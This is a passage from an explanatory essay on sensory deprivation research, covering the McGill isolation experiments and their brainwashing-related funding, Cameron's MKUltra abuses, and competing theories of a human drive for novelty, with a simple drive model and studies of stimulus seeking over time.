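# Sensory deprivation and prolonged isolation as tests of a human drive for novelty

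## The McGill experiments and what they were meant to test

Sensory deprivation is the deliberate reduction of sensory stimulation, usually through darkness, silence and stillness. Psychologists began studying it in the laboratory in 1951, when a group at McGill University in Montreal paid male students to lie on a bed for days with almost nothing to look at, listen to or touch. Many left early, although they only had to lie there. Most of those who stayed a day or more saw things that were not there, their thinking suffered, and some became easier to persuade. Donald Hebb, who headed McGill's psychology department and started the work, took this as evidence that people need varied stimulation much as they need food, as did others after him.

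Researchers have since looked for the same drive for novelty in volunteers in dark rooms, in crews who winter in Antarctica or live for months in mock spacecraft, and in prisoners in solitary confinement. Some computer scientists build learning programs with a rough counterpart of this drive.

In psychology, a drive is a motive that strengthens while its object is missing and weakens once the object arrives. Hunger is the standard case, and psychologists call the weakening satiation. The object of a novelty drive would be new, varied or informative stimulation. If someone with such a drive spent a day in an empty room, they should want something to read more in the evening than at noon, and less after an hour with a newspaper.

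The McGill experiments are better described as perceptual deprivation than as sensory deprivation. Strictly, sensory deprivation means reducing stimulation of every kind, as in a dark, silent room. Perceptual deprivation means providing plenty of stimulation without pattern or change, and the McGill students lay in even white light with a constant hum in their ears. The distinction matters because, as Samson (1966) observed, most of the evidence by then suggested that strong unpatterned stimulation had more drastic effects than darkness and silence. Samson suggested that the sense receptors may be more active of their own accord in the dark, or that people may be more used to darkness. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people seek sheer quantity of stimulation, since darkness ought then to be worse.

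### The cubicle

Doane's doctoral thesis, *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (1955), gives the fullest first-hand description of the method, which was essentially the same as in the earlier McGill studies. The student lay on a comfortable bed in a small cubicle lined with white cloth, under a shielded sixty-watt lamp that stayed on day and night. He wore a translucent plastic mask, even at meals and in the toilet, that let through diffuse light but no shapes. He also wore cotton gloves under stiff cardboard cuffs that ran from his elbows to beyond his fingertips, so he could feel very little with his hands. The cuffs and gloves came off when he ate. The walls kept out some of the building's noise, and fans and an air conditioner masked more.

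Later accounts disagree about how much the students could see. Oosenbrug's history of the department, *Building a “Cross-Roads Discipline” at McGill University* (2020), describes goggles that blocked vision completely. Doane, who helped run the experiments, is the better witness on this point, and Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, a press report from the period, also describes the students looking into a foggy glow.

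The students were not completely isolated. Each could talk with the people outside through a microphone and a speaker near his head. He ate sitting on the edge of the bed at the open door of the cubicle, at first whenever he asked and later at three fairly regular times a day, and he could smoke a cigarette after each meal. Experimenters recorded his brain rhythms at intervals through electrodes glued to his scalp, and they tested his sense of touch and his orientation after 48 and 72 hours. For seven of Doane's students, they also measured pulse, temperature, blood pressure and metabolic rate every day. The students became restless despite these interruptions.

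Volunteers were paid twenty dollars for each 24 hours. *Isolation*, in Canada's History, recounts the recollections of John Zubek, a psychologist then on the McGill staff who later ran his own isolation laboratory in Manitoba. In notes for a speech, he recalled that students gave up summer jobs to take part and that the university switchboard jammed, though he may have embellished the story. Doane describes stricter recruitment. The experimenters showed each volunteer the apparatus, told him what to expect, and turned away anyone who doubted that he could stand it. They asked him not to volunteer unless he meant to stay for an agreed term of three to six days, but told him that nobody would make him stay if he found the conditions intolerable.

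The screening matters because it selected young men who had seen the bed and the cuffs, wanted the money, and thought they could manage.

### How many students, and how long they stayed

Reports differ on the number of subjects. Reviews usually give 22 for the first published study, the 1954 article by W. H. Bexton, Woodburn Heron and T. H. Scott. Doane counts 29, but he includes Scott's thesis of the same year, which is probably where the extra students come from. Doane's experiment then added 13 students in the cubicle and four who wore only the mask and electrodes. These four earned fifteen dollars a day and spent their time talking, walking about and listening to records and the radio.

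The hours that Doane lists give a fair picture of how long people lasted. The medians here are worked out from his figures.

| Group | People | Shortest stay | Median | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the earlier studies (those with listed hours) | 18 | 30 hours | 75 hours | 135 hours |
| Doane's students in the cubicle | 13 | 46 hours | 94 hours | 120 hours |
| Students who wore only the mask | 4 | 78 hours | 86 hours | 110 hours |
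| Experimenters who tried the cubicle themselves | 3 | 144 hours | 146 hours | 150 hours |

The figures for the earlier studies probably overstate how long the students lasted. Doane lists hours only for the 18 who reported hallucinations whose timing he could determine, and a man who left on the first afternoon had little chance to hallucinate. Time's reporter wrote that some students quit after one day and others held out for six. Among Doane's own 13, two came out before three full days, the shortest term anyone had agreed to, and nobody reached six. Because the agreed terms varied between students, the hours alone do not show how many left early.

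According to Oosenbrug, Hebb wanted to observe people for up to six weeks, but no one stayed longer than a week. Some people do seem able to last a week. In Potter's 1970 thesis, *The Effects of Perceptual Deprivation on Sleep in Human Subjects*, which Heron supervised at McMaster University, eight people underwent perceptual deprivation for either four or seven days.

The longest stays, in the bottom row of the table, belong to three experimenters whose initials match those of Scott, Doane and Heron. They went into the cubicle before Doane's experiment began and stayed about six days, although they reported as wide a range of visual disturbances as any of the students. They may simply have decided beforehand to stay that long. But they also knew what the experiment was for and had a stake in finishing it, and they are unlikely to have needed less variety than the students did. How long someone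 puts up with the cubicle therefore seems a poor measure of how much stimulation his brain needs.

### What the students did with nothing to do

According to Time, most of the subjects slept for the first few hours and then grew more and more restless. They squirmed, whistled, sang, talked to themselves, and welcomed any interruption, even a request over the intercom to do sums. When left alone again, some tried to go over their studies or think through an intellectual problem, but for the most part they could not keep it up and their thoughts wandered. The subjects also asked repeatedly for recordings so dull that hardly anyone would choose them outside the experiment.

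By Oosenbrug's rough timeline, the students found it harder and harder to solve problems in their heads after the first day. By the second, they could barely organise their thoughts, plan ahead or review anything mentally, and some complained that they could no longer even daydream. Most people daydream when they are bored, so losing that ability suggests that the problem was more than a lack of entertainment.

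The test results support the same conclusion as the students' complaints, though less firmly. According to Doane's summary, the earlier McGill studies found confusion and impaired problem-solving during isolation and just after it. Time reported that students' mental arithmetic dropped to primary-school level, and that after their release they had headaches, could not study and lost some of their handwriting skill, sometimes for as long as 24 hours.

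Doane's thesis shows how much the results depend on the comparison and the timing. He tested his students before and after their time in the cubicle, and gave the same tests at about the same interval to 13 control students who had not been isolated. People tend to do better on a test the second time, so the effect of isolation has to be judged by whether the isolated students gained less than the controls. Most of the tests concerned vision, but the last in the series, a pencil maze and three short tests of perceptual speed, came closest to ordinary mental work. On the maze, the isolated students improved by about 2.1 points and the controls by about 3.5. The isolated students did slightly worse on all three speed tests the second time, while the controls improved on two and declined less on the other. All four differences are in the direction one would expect if isolation dulls the mind,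 but none came close to statistical significance.

That weak result is not surprising. Testing began about twenty minutes after the student left the cubicle and took some two and a half hours, with the paper-and-pencil tests at the end. Doane remarks that the students had largely recovered before testing started. With 13 people in each group, only a large effect would have shown up. It is therefore reasonable to say that thinking suffered in the cubicle, but much less safe to say that the damage lasted beyond the first hours.

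The visual tests gave clearer differences. Of 21 scores, four separated the cubicle students from the controls at the five per cent level, where chance alone would produce about one. The strongest difference was in the autokinetic effect, the illusion that a single point of light drifts in a dark room, which was more persistent in students fresh from isolation. They also judged the size of distant objects less accurately, matching them more to the size of the image on the retina than to their real size. But their visual acuity rose slightly, though not significantly, and Winston Mahatoo, who tested the same students for a separate thesis, found that their sense of touch had become finer.

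### Brainwashing, monotonous work and Hebb's theory

The experiments had a military purpose. On 1 June 1951, officials and scientists from Canada, Britain and the United States met in secret at the Ritz-Carlton Hotel in Montreal to discuss brainwashing, the supposed ability of Communist captors to make prisoners adopt new beliefs and confess to things they had not done. Hebb attended with two Montreal psychiatrists. According to Canada's History, two representatives of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were also there. Nobody at the meeting knew what methods the Soviets used. Hebb suggested that isolation from ordinary perception might be one of them and offered to study it. In September the Defence Research Board, which funded military science in Canada, awarded him a contract under the label X-38.

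Oosenbrug lists what the contract covered: how long people would tolerate isolation, whether they would listen to dull or distasteful material, whether their attitudes would change, whether their intellect would suffer, and whether they would hallucinate or show other effects. The list seems to reflect worries about interrogation. A test of a drive would need to find out whether the wish for stimulation grows hour by hour and fades once satisfied, and the list includes no plan for this. Hebb did think of the project as a study of motivation, and in September 1952 he described the contract work as an extensive study of human motivation. But the experiments were designed around the list, so any drive had to be inferred from how the students behaved.

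When news of the research began to leak in early 1954, defence officials told the public that its purpose was to learn how people cope with monotonous work. Time's article also gives the research a practical purpose, with examples of men at radar screens who miss a blip after hours of nothing and drivers who crash on monotonous highways. Only its last paragraph mentions Communist confessions, as something that had occurred to "many observers" and on which Heron would not speculate. The true purpose came out in 1956, in testimony before the United States Congress. Even so, *The Pathology of Boredom* (Heron, 1957), an article for the general public, kept to monotony and led with aviators who hallucinate on long flights. According to a passage from it, reprinted fifty years later in Scientific American's *The Modern Condition -- Utility of Flight -- News from Africa*, Hebb obtained the 1951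 grant to study soldiers and industrial workers who do little but watch instruments. Boredom at a radar screen was a real problem, and the findings may well bear on it, but it was not why the Board paid for the research.

According to Canada's History, the government cancelled Hebb's funding in 1954 because of the press exposure. By then, copies of the results had gone to the CIA and all three branches of the American military. Oosenbrug dates the student experiments from 1951 to 1955, so some of the work evidently continued after the cancellation.

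Hebb also had scientific reasons that predated the meeting. In his book *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he proposed that thinking consists of activity in cell assemblies, groups of nerve cells that early sensory experience has organised to work together. In 1947 he had compared rats his daughters reared as pets at home with rats from laboratory cages, and he reported that experience in infancy had a lasting effect on how well the adult animals solved problems. His student Hymovitch then found that surroundings made this difference only while the animals were growing. On that evidence, one might have expected a healthy adult to get by on what he had already learned. Doane drew another prediction from Hebb's theory. If orderly thought depends on a continual interplay between the brain's own activity and sensory input, then reducing that input for long enough should disorganise even a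 mature brain. The students' muddled thinking and warped vision fit that prediction well.

### Ewen Cameron's patients

People often confuse the McGill student experiments with the work of Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist at the Allan Memorial Institute, which also belonged to McGill. Cameron's subjects were patients who had come to him for psychiatric treatment and had not given informed consent to what he did. Between 1957 and 1964, with money from the CIA's secret MKUltra programme on the control of human behaviour, he gave them intensive electroshock, kept some asleep with drugs for weeks, and played them recorded messages for up to sixteen hours a day, which left many with permanent memory loss.

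Cameron took the idea of isolating patients from Hebb's work, and the two psychiatrists who joined Hebb at the Ritz-Carlton came from the Allan Memorial. But Hebb's subjects were healthy, took no drugs and were free to leave, and some did. Their consent was still incomplete, since the sponsors kept the purpose of the research secret and the students are unlikely to have known it. Cameron's cases cannot help answer whether there is a novelty drive, because nobody can separate the effects of isolation from those of the electroshock and heavy sedation his patients also received.

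### What the cubicle took away

The McGill results make it easy to confuse a need with a drive. A person can need something without wanting it. Someone who breathes pure nitrogen passes out for lack of oxygen but doesn't feel suffocated, because the urge to breathe comes mainly from the build-up of carbon dioxide. The students' visual disturbances and poor thinking are evidence that they needed stimulation, and Doane accordingly concluded that normal vision depends on patterned stimulation within some optimum range. Whether they also had a drive for stimulation has to be judged from what they tried to get.

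The experiments' best evidence for a drive for novelty is the students' restlessness and their requests for recordings, but both leave room for doubt. Such a drive would produce growing restlessness, but so would days of lying down in cardboard cuffs with electrodes glued to the scalp. A dull talk contains little that is new the first time and almost nothing the second, so a student who asks to hear it again may want any change in what he hears, even a familiar one, or he may want to hear a human voice.

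Doane's four students with only the mask show how one might begin to separate these factors. They had company, music and freedom to move, and lacked only the sight of shapes. Three of the four still had the same perceptual disturbances as the men in the cubicle, so losing patterned vision seems to be enough to cause them, without the bed or the solitude. But Doane was interested in vision, and his results for this group cover what they saw and how their brain rhythms changed, not whether they grew as desperate for something to happen as the men in the cubicle did. That comparison would be the most useful one for testing a theory of a novelty drive.

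The behaviour that made the experiments famous could have had many causes, because the cubicle took away more than variety. Students also lost company, exercise, the use of their hands, any useful occupation, and most of their say over the day, including over the lamp, which stayed on the whole time. A man who asked to be let out on the third day may have wanted something new to see or hear, or he may mainly have wanted someone to talk to and control over what happened next.

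## Four explanations of why doing nothing is hard to bear

One of the McGill students badly needed money, yet he gave up twenty dollars a day for lying still and took a hard labour job that paid seven or eight. Hebb (1955) mentioned him in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* to show how difficult the cubicle was to bear. But hard labour offers workmates, exercise and free evenings as well as something to look at, so the story fits several explanations.

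Psychologists have offered four explanations. People may have a drive for novelty. They may suffer because the setting leads them to expect suffering. They may miss company and control over what happens to them. Or they may need time to get used to low stimulation, which can then be neutral or even restful. More than one explanation can be true of the same person. Myers, Murphy and Smith studied people who spent four days in a dark, quiet cubicle, and concluded in their United States Army report, *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, that the effects seem to depend on many conditions besides isolation itself.

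### Hebb's optimal level of arousal

Hebb was slow to accept the idea of a drive. Drive theorists before 1930 thought that hunger, thirst, pain, sex and maternal feeling supplied the energy for an animal's behavior, and that learned habits directed it. By 1945 Hebb thought a separate source of energy was unnecessary. Nerve cells fire without outside prompting, so a well-fed brain is always active, and psychologists only have to explain which direction the activity takes.

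He cited as support an experiment in a city school, where some 600 pupils aged 6 to 15 were suddenly told that they didn't have to work unless they wanted to. The punishment for disturbing others was being sent out to play, and the reward for good behaviour was more work. He reported that within a day or two all the pupils found they preferred work to no work, within limits. The children may also have guessed what their teachers hoped for, and making play a punishment probably made it less attractive.

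The McGill results changed Hebb's mind because the students stopped thinking clearly. They were content and coherent for four or five hours and then could not follow a connected train of thought, though they showed no serious emotional disturbance. That should not happen if the brain organises and powers its own thinking. The students' restlessness did not change his mind, because he thought a tendency to seek varied stimulation, which animal research already supported, would explain it well enough. Doane, writing at about the same time, took Hebb's theory to predict the confused thinking. Since Hebb himself saw it as a difficulty for his theory, it is weak evidence that the theory was right all along.

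Hebb found a solution in recent discoveries about the brain stem. Signals from the senses reach the cortex, the brain's outer layer, by two routes. The direct route quickly carries specific information, such as the shape of a cup. The other route runs through a tangle of fibres in the brain stem, which scrambles the signals and spreads them widely. These signals no longer carry specific information, but they keep the cortex alert enough to use what arrives by the direct route. Hebb called this alertness arousal and proposed that it is the same as drive, because it energises behaviour without directing it.

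On this view, people function best at a moderate level of arousal. They tend to repeat whatever raises arousal when it is too low and whatever lowers it when it is too high. The theory therefore accounts for why people enjoy murder stories, difficult card games and mild danger, as well as why they are miserable in an empty room. It also connects the need for stimulation with the drive to seek it. A shortage of arousal explains both findings, because it should make a student think badly and look for something to rouse him.

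According to Zubek's (1972) review of the field, *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, arousal seems to depend mainly on surroundings that keep changing. This fits the evidence better than the idea that arousal depends on the amount of light and sound, which Samson's comparison with darkness suggests is wrong.

Measuring arousal is harder. Ludvigh (1971), in *Extraversion and Preferred Level of Sensory Stimulation*, reviews studies in which subjects' brain rhythms kept slowing throughout deprivation. Their skin response, a sign of bodily alertness, fell for an hour or two and then rose until the end of the session. The claim that deprived people have too little arousal therefore depends on treating brain rhythms as a better measure than skin response.

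The effects that lasted after release are hard to explain by any simple drive. Hebb reports that the students' motivation to study stayed disturbed for 24 hours or more. Someone who has gone without food for three days wants a meal, and one might expect a student deprived of stimulation to be eager for his books. Hebb offered his ideas as lines for future research and said they were not yet explanations.

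### Curiosity, information and variety

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne also linked the wish for novelty to arousal. An encyclopedia entry from Salem Press credits him with the idea that each person has an optimal level of arousal and chooses activities that maintain it. Berlyne distinguished curiosity, which has a particular object, from boredom. Someone who glimpses an odd shape in a hedge wants to know what that shape is, whereas a bored person looks for stimulation from any source. Boredom therefore explains better than curiosity why students in the cubicle repeatedly asked for a recording of an old stock-market report.

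Berlyne and Hebb disagreed about how monotony affects arousal. Hebb thought an empty room leaves people with too little arousal, and that something interesting raises it. Berlyne suspected that monotony raises arousal, and that something interesting brings relief by lowering it. The slowing brain rhythms support Hebb's view, but the rising skin response supports Berlyne's.

Austin Jones, another psychologist, proposed a drive for information in the engineer's sense, in which an event carries more information the less predictable it is. A lamp that always flashes exactly once every second gives a watcher no information. If it instead flashes or stays dark at random each second, with even odds, it gives one bit per second. Someone with this drive should work harder for the random lamp, even though both are equally bright when lit. Jones's experiments suggested that people do, but Ludvigh argues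 that they do not establish a drive for information, because arousal could also explain the results.

The engineer's definition fits only some of what people enjoy. The hiss of an untuned radio is about as unpredictable as sound can be, yet few people listen to it for pleasure. Hebb reports that a student might ask to hear a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol 15 to 20 times in 30 hours, by which time he probably knew it by heart. In a passage that Ludvigh quotes, Jones concludes that deprivation makes people seek stimuli "of a meaningful verbal sort", which rules out the radio hiss. The alcohol talk is still a problem for the definition, since it stayed meaningful but soon stopped being informative.

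Schultz (1965), in *Sensory Restriction*, proposed that people have a drive for variety itself. He thought they try to maintain a balance, which he called sensoristasis by analogy with homeostasis, the body's regulation of such things as temperature and blood sugar. Harper and Zubek (1976), in *Changes in critical flicker frequency during prolonged visual deprivation*, explain this as a balance between how much the input varies and how sensitive the person is to it. When variety is low, the person can look for more, and the brain can also become more sensitive to the input that remains.

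Schultz therefore predicted that deprivation would sharpen the senses. Earlier studies at Zubek's laboratory in Manitoba mostly supported this prediction. After a week without normal vision, volunteers did better on tests of touch, hearing and smell, and on some tests of taste, and were more sensitive to heat and pain. Harper and Zubek then looked for the same improvement in vision. For a week, 12 students wore black masks, 12 wore white masks that let in diffuse light, and 12 lived in the same conditions with their eyes uncovered. On ten occasions, the experimenters measured how fast a light could flicker before it looked steady. They found no significant differences between the groups.

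A general alerting of the brain should sharpen the covered sense along with the others, so Harper and Zubek suggested that Schultz's theory may be too general. But their experiment was a mild test, because the students lived in pairs, could talk and listen to the radio, and cannot have been very short of variety. It also tested only sensitivity, and people might want variety whether or not their eyesight improves.

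If the senses do sharpen, less stimulation should be enough. Schultz's theory therefore allows for people growing used to quiet, which makes it harder to distinguish from the adaptation account than Hebb's or Jones's is.

### The drive as a calculation

The calculation below uses invented units of novelty to show what a novelty drive would involve. It is modelled on homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory in which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin define reward as the amount by which an event reduces a drive. They developed the theory for bodily needs such as food, water and warmth.

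Let the deficit, x, be the gap between the level of novelty someone seeks and the level they have recently received. Suppose it starts at zero and grows by one unit each empty hour, and that discomfort equals x². One unit of novelty, perhaps a short news bulletin, lowers the deficit by one and so reduces discomfort by x² − (x − 1)² = 2x − 1.

| Deficit | Discomfort before | Discomfort after one unit of novelty | Worth of that unit |
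|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 81 | 19 |

The same bulletin is worth more than six times as much after ten empty hours as after two. If more bulletins follow at once, the second is worth 17, the third 15, and the tenth 1. The model therefore shows the growth and satiation that mark a drive. An eleventh bulletin would take the listener past the level he seeks and add one unit of discomfort, which corresponds to the overstimulation at the far end of Hebb's scale.

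Because discomfort is the square of x, a bulletin is worth more to a student later in the day. If discomfort equalled x, every bulletin would be worth 1 whether it came in the second hour or the tenth, and a student would have no reason to press a button harder as the day went on. So if an experiment found that the wish for stimulation stayed constant, it would count against a drive that follows the square of x, but it would not prove that people are indifferent to monotony.

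The deficit may also stop growing. If "recently" means the last two days, the recent level reaches zero after two empty days and cannot fall further. People would then be very uncomfortable, but no more so on the fifth day than on the third.

Hebb, Jones and Schultz can all use this model, but x would be missing arousal for Hebb, missing information for Jones and missing variation for Schultz. On the fifteenth hearing, the alcohol talk supplies almost no information, so it would hardly reduce x for Jones. It may still rouse the listener a little, and it varies more than the hum of a fan, so it would reduce x for Hebb and Schultz.

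### Expectation

Martin Orne and Scheibe (1964) suspected that some of the distress in sensory deprivation experiments came from the way the experiments were run rather than from the deprivation itself. Volunteers try to work out what an experiment is about and what people usually do in it, and Orne called the cues that guide them demand characteristics. He and Scheibe compared the influence of these cues to the placebo effect in drug research, where a patient may feel better because of the chemical, the act of taking a pill, or both.

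Deprivation laboratories had many such cues. Some had a panic button, which suggested to volunteers that other people may have needed it. Some made volunteers sign alarming liability releases or undergo psychiatric screening first. Even a window and a microphone can be cues. One of Orne and Scheibe's subjects asked why anyone would be watching and listening unless they expected something unusual to happen.

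The McGill students also received cues at recruitment. The warnings and the promise of release were considerate, but they also gave the students reason to expect that the next few days would be an ordeal.

Orne and Scheibe thought that cues can shape what people actually feel, and that their own subjects were really uncomfortable rather than pretending. In their experiment, alarming preparations made four hours in an ordinary lit room unpleasant for many of the volunteers, which shows that expectation can produce such discomfort. The experiment cannot establish how much of the McGill students' discomfort came from expectation, and Orne and Scheibe say explicitly that their data are not evidence about the effects of actually restricting the senses.

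Goggles and arm cuffs are themselves cues, so no experimenter can remove every cue and keep the deprivation. Orne and Scheibe proposed keeping the deprivation the same and giving different groups different reasons for it. If volunteers who think they are testing a rest cure suffer as much as volunteers who think they are testing their breaking point, expectation explains little of the suffering.

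Expectation is least able to explain effects that nobody would think to produce. A student who thinks isolation will dull his mind may well perform badly on a maze, but it is less clear how that belief would make his sense of touch finer, as Mahatoo found among the students in Doane's experiment.

### Loss of company and control

One explanation is that an empty room is hard to bear mainly because nobody else is in it. People depend on one another from birth, and *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* (Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that even ten hours alone can produce a craving for company that resembles hunger. A student who kept asking for the alcohol talk may just have wanted to hear somebody speak.

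The loss of control may matter as much. A dark room may be restful for someone who can leave but frightening for someone locked inside. Marazziti and colleagues list voluntariness among the factors that most affect how people respond to deprivation, although their narrative review did not formally grade the studies. The McGill students were free to leave, but doing so meant losing money and quitting before the agreed term, and they had little control over their days while they stayed.

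Researchers can study the loss of company and the loss of control separately. A hermit lives alone but decides how to spend his day, while a prisoner in a shared cell has company but little control. A light switch would have given a McGill student some control over his day while adding very little novelty. Zuckerman, Persky and colleagues (1968), in *Responses to confinement*, examined sensory deprivation, social isolation, restricted movement and "set" (what subjects have been led to expect) as distinct factors. With such designs, researchers can distinguish between explanations that the original cubicle experiments could not separate.

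Separating a need for company from a need for novelty is harder. Krpan (2022), in *Exploring the need for external input*, asked 397 American adults how far they agreed with 30 statements about needing other people, material things, or new and intense experiences. The answers fell into three main groups, as Krpan had intended, which suggests that the needs are distinct. But the need for people and the need for new experiences were strongly correlated (0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The questionnaire may explain some of this, because agreement with any statement counted as more need, so people who tend to agree with statements would score high on everything. Even so, a volunteer who badly misses novelty probably also badly misses people.

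Company is one of the richest sources of novelty, because other people say unpredictable things. Loneliness could therefore be a shortage of surprises, and a love of recorded talks could be a sign of loneliness, so neither shows whether people need novelty or company. To find out, a researcher would have to offer novelty without people, such as changing patterns of light, or people without much novelty, such as a familiar companion who hardly speaks.

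### Adaptation

The Canadian psychologist Peter Suedfeld became the best-known advocate of the view that many people tolerate low stimulation well and that some benefit from it. He promoted restricted environmental stimulation therapy, or REST, the voluntary use of dark, quiet rooms or flotation tanks. Suedfeld (1980) devoted a book to sensory deprivation and its therapeutic uses. Opinion later shifted, and Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991), in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, described REST as widely regarded as beneficial.

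The adaptation account starts from the fact that people judge their surroundings against what they are used to. Someone who enters a silent room from a busy city notices what is missing. After a while the silence becomes normal, and a small event, such as a change in the light, is enough to hold their interest. Tibetan Buddhists have long used darkness for retreats, which they presumably would not do if everyone's need for stimulation were high and fixed.

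The body can adjust in a similar way. Marazziti and colleagues describe studies of cave explorers whose cortisol, a stress hormone, rose sharply before they went underground, even in experts, and reportedly fell as they got used to the cave. The fall is consistent with adaptation, but the rise came before the cave had deprived them of anything, so it is better evidence for the effect of expectation.

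In the model above, adaptation means that the level of novelty a person seeks goes down. Suppose a person with a deficit of 10 comes to seek 6 units less. The deficit falls to 4 although nothing new has happened, discomfort falls from 100 to 16, and one bulletin now reduces discomfort by 7 instead of 19.

The McGill students grew more restless with time, which seems to contradict this account. An advocate of adaptation can reply that a few days is too short, or that cardboard cuffs and a lamp that never goes off are hard to get used to. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the account hard to disprove. Its supporters need to specify roughly how long adjustment takes and which conditions allow it. Otherwise they can count every calm subject as adapted and every miserable one as not adapted yet.

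### What the four accounts predict

The table lists what we would expect if each account were the main explanation. The entries are inferences from the theories, and the theorists did not make all of these predictions.

| | Novelty drive | Expectation | Loss of company and control | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of stimulus seeking over time | Grows with time spent without stimulation and falls after a supply of it | Grows if people believe that isolation gets harder | Grows for voices, contact and choices, much less for lights or patterns | May grow at first, then levels off and falls |
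| Quitting | More common when there is less variety | More common after warnings, release forms and panic buttons | More common among people who are alone or have little say | Mostly early, while people are still adjusting |
| Hallucinations | More common as deprivation lasts longer, if imagery can stand in for missing input | More common when people have heard that they may occur | No clear prediction, though imagined company would fit | Fade as people settle |
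| Persuasion | People listen eagerly to any message, but need not believe it | People change their views if they think the experimenter expects it | People give way to please the only person who talks to them | Little effect once people have settled |
| Course of a stay lasting months | Discomfort grows or stays high until something new arrives | Follows what people have heard about such stays | Follows relations with companions and freedom to decide things | A hard start, then a steady and tolerable routine |

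All four explanations predict that some people will quit, so quitting alone cannot show which one is right. It helps to distinguish them only when researchers change one condition at a time, for example by removing the panic button while keeping the darkness. The student who left for hard labour changed nearly every condition at once, so that case cannot separate the explanations.

Growth in stimulus seeking over time is better evidence for a novelty drive, but loneliness or expectation could also explain it. Loneliness should grow with time too, and most people would guess that the third day of isolation is worse than the first. A novelty drive makes two more demanding predictions, that the wish for stimulation should weaken after people receive some and that varied lights should satisfy it without human contact. Lights should not relieve loneliness in this way, and expectation could produce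 the pattern only if the subjects guessed it.

Hallucinations have little to do with whether people seek novelty. To explain them, a drive theorist has to add that the brain can supply its own imagery when the world provides none, and someone could accept that without believing in a drive. Persuasion raises a similar problem. A bored student may listen to propaganda because there is nothing else to hear, as a novelty drive predicts. But if he also comes to believe it, poor concentration or a wish to please the experimenter would explain the change at least as well as the drive would.

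A novelty drive and adaptation differ most clearly in stays of several months, though even then they can look alike. Complaints might level off even if nobody has adjusted, because a deficit that has reached its limit stops growing. The crew's response to something new would show the difference. If the deficit were stuck at 10, the first new book to reach a winter crew would be worth 19 units to its reader. If the crew had come to seek less novelty and the deficit had fallen to 4, the same book would be worth 7.

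## Whether the wish for stimulation grows with time spent without it

The paper *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* describes psychologists' standard way of showing that an animal is hungry. The experimenter withholds food for a set number of hours, measures a behaviour that varies with those hours, such as running or pressing a bar, and then lets the animal eat its fill. If the animal presses harder the longer it has gone without food and stops after a meal, hunger is a good explanation.

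The same steps would test a drive for novelty. An experimenter could keep people in a dark, quiet room for different lengths of time, count how often they press a button for lights, then give them plenty of stimulation and count again. Several laboratories ran the deprivation part in the 1950s and 1960s and generally found that the wish for stimulation grew with time spent without it. There is much less evidence on what happens to the wish after people are given plenty of stimulation.

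### Jones's coloured lights

Austin Jones and his colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh ran the experiments that Zubek considered the most complete and rigorous of their kind. Jones, Wilkinson and Braden published one of the main reports in 1961. Volunteers spent up to two days in sensory deprivation, then received a device that let them call up sequences of lights or sounds whenever they liked. Some sequences were more predictable than others.

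Jones measured unpredictability in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so an event that is sure to happen carries none and a rare one carries many. The information per flash in a sequence, also called entropy, is the average of the bits for each colour, weighted by how often that colour appears.

| Sequence | Calculation | Bits per flash |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green equally likely | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 | 1 |
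| Red 90% of the time, green 10% | 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 | 0.47 |
| Always red | 1 × 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, each green flash carries more than three bits of information, but green flashes are so rare that the average stays low.

The calculation assumes that each flash is independent of the one before. If red and green strictly alternate, each still appears half the time, but a watcher who has spotted the pattern learns nothing from the next flash. Alternating lights change colour every time and random ones only about half the time, so an experimenter can offer both to find out whether people want change or unpredictability. Complexity is a separate property, since a fixed cycle of six colours is more complex than a random mixture of two but carries no information once the watcher knows it.

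Jones varied the information, complexity and fluctuation of his sequences. As Zubek reports, he concluded that people sought information more than complexity or fluctuation. He also found that the rate of pressing rose linearly with the length of the earlier deprivation, at least up to two days.

The model in the previous section predicts a straight line if people press in proportion to what a unit of novelty is worth to them. When discomfort equals the square of the deficit x, one unit is worth 2x − 1, which rises by the same amount every hour. If discomfort equalled x, the line would be flat. If it equalled x cubed, a unit would be worth 61 at a deficit of 5 and 271 at a deficit of 10, and the line would curve sharply upwards. Jones's result fits the square best, although the model is too simple for the exact power to mean much. The deficit is also a guess, because nobody can measure it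 separately from the pressing it is supposed to explain.

The preference for unpredictable lights is stronger evidence of a drive for novelty than the rise in pressing over time. Volunteers might press more after two days because they think they should be desperate by then. They are less likely to guess that the experimenter cared about the difference between random and regular flashes. Loneliness does not explain the preference well either, since random flashes would not relieve it any more than regular ones.

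### Stock-market reports

The McGill group had already seen signs that the wish for stimulation grows with time. Zubek describes two experiments in which Bexton found that people usually asked for stimulation of any kind after several days of perceptual deprivation. In one, Bexton offered subjects many dull recordings, including excerpts from stock-market reports, soap-opera advertisements and religious sermons for children. The subjects asked for more of these in the second half of their stay than in the first. Sleep may partly explain the difference, since according to Time, most McGill subjects slept through the first few hours.

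Researchers at a United States Navy institute in Maryland repeated the test with comparison conditions. In their first study, which Smith and Myers published in 1966, each of 36 Navy men spent 24 hours in sensory deprivation and 24 hours confined with many diversions. In both conditions they could listen to a dull stock-market report. Zubek counts the results as confirming McGill's. Because the same men experienced both conditions, differences in personality cannot explain why they wanted the report more in one than in the other.

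A day is too short to show much about growth, so the Navy group went on to week-long studies. *Stimulation Seeking Throughout Seven Days of Sensory Deprivation* describes an experiment with 60 volunteers. Forty lived alone in small, dark, quiet rooms with little to do. The other 20 also lived in the laboratory but had lights and recreational materials, and could talk over an intercom with another man in their group if both wanted to. For one hour on the first, fourth and seventh days, each man could listen to boring stock reports. The deprived men listened significantly more than the controls on the fourth and seventh days, and the gap widened over the week.

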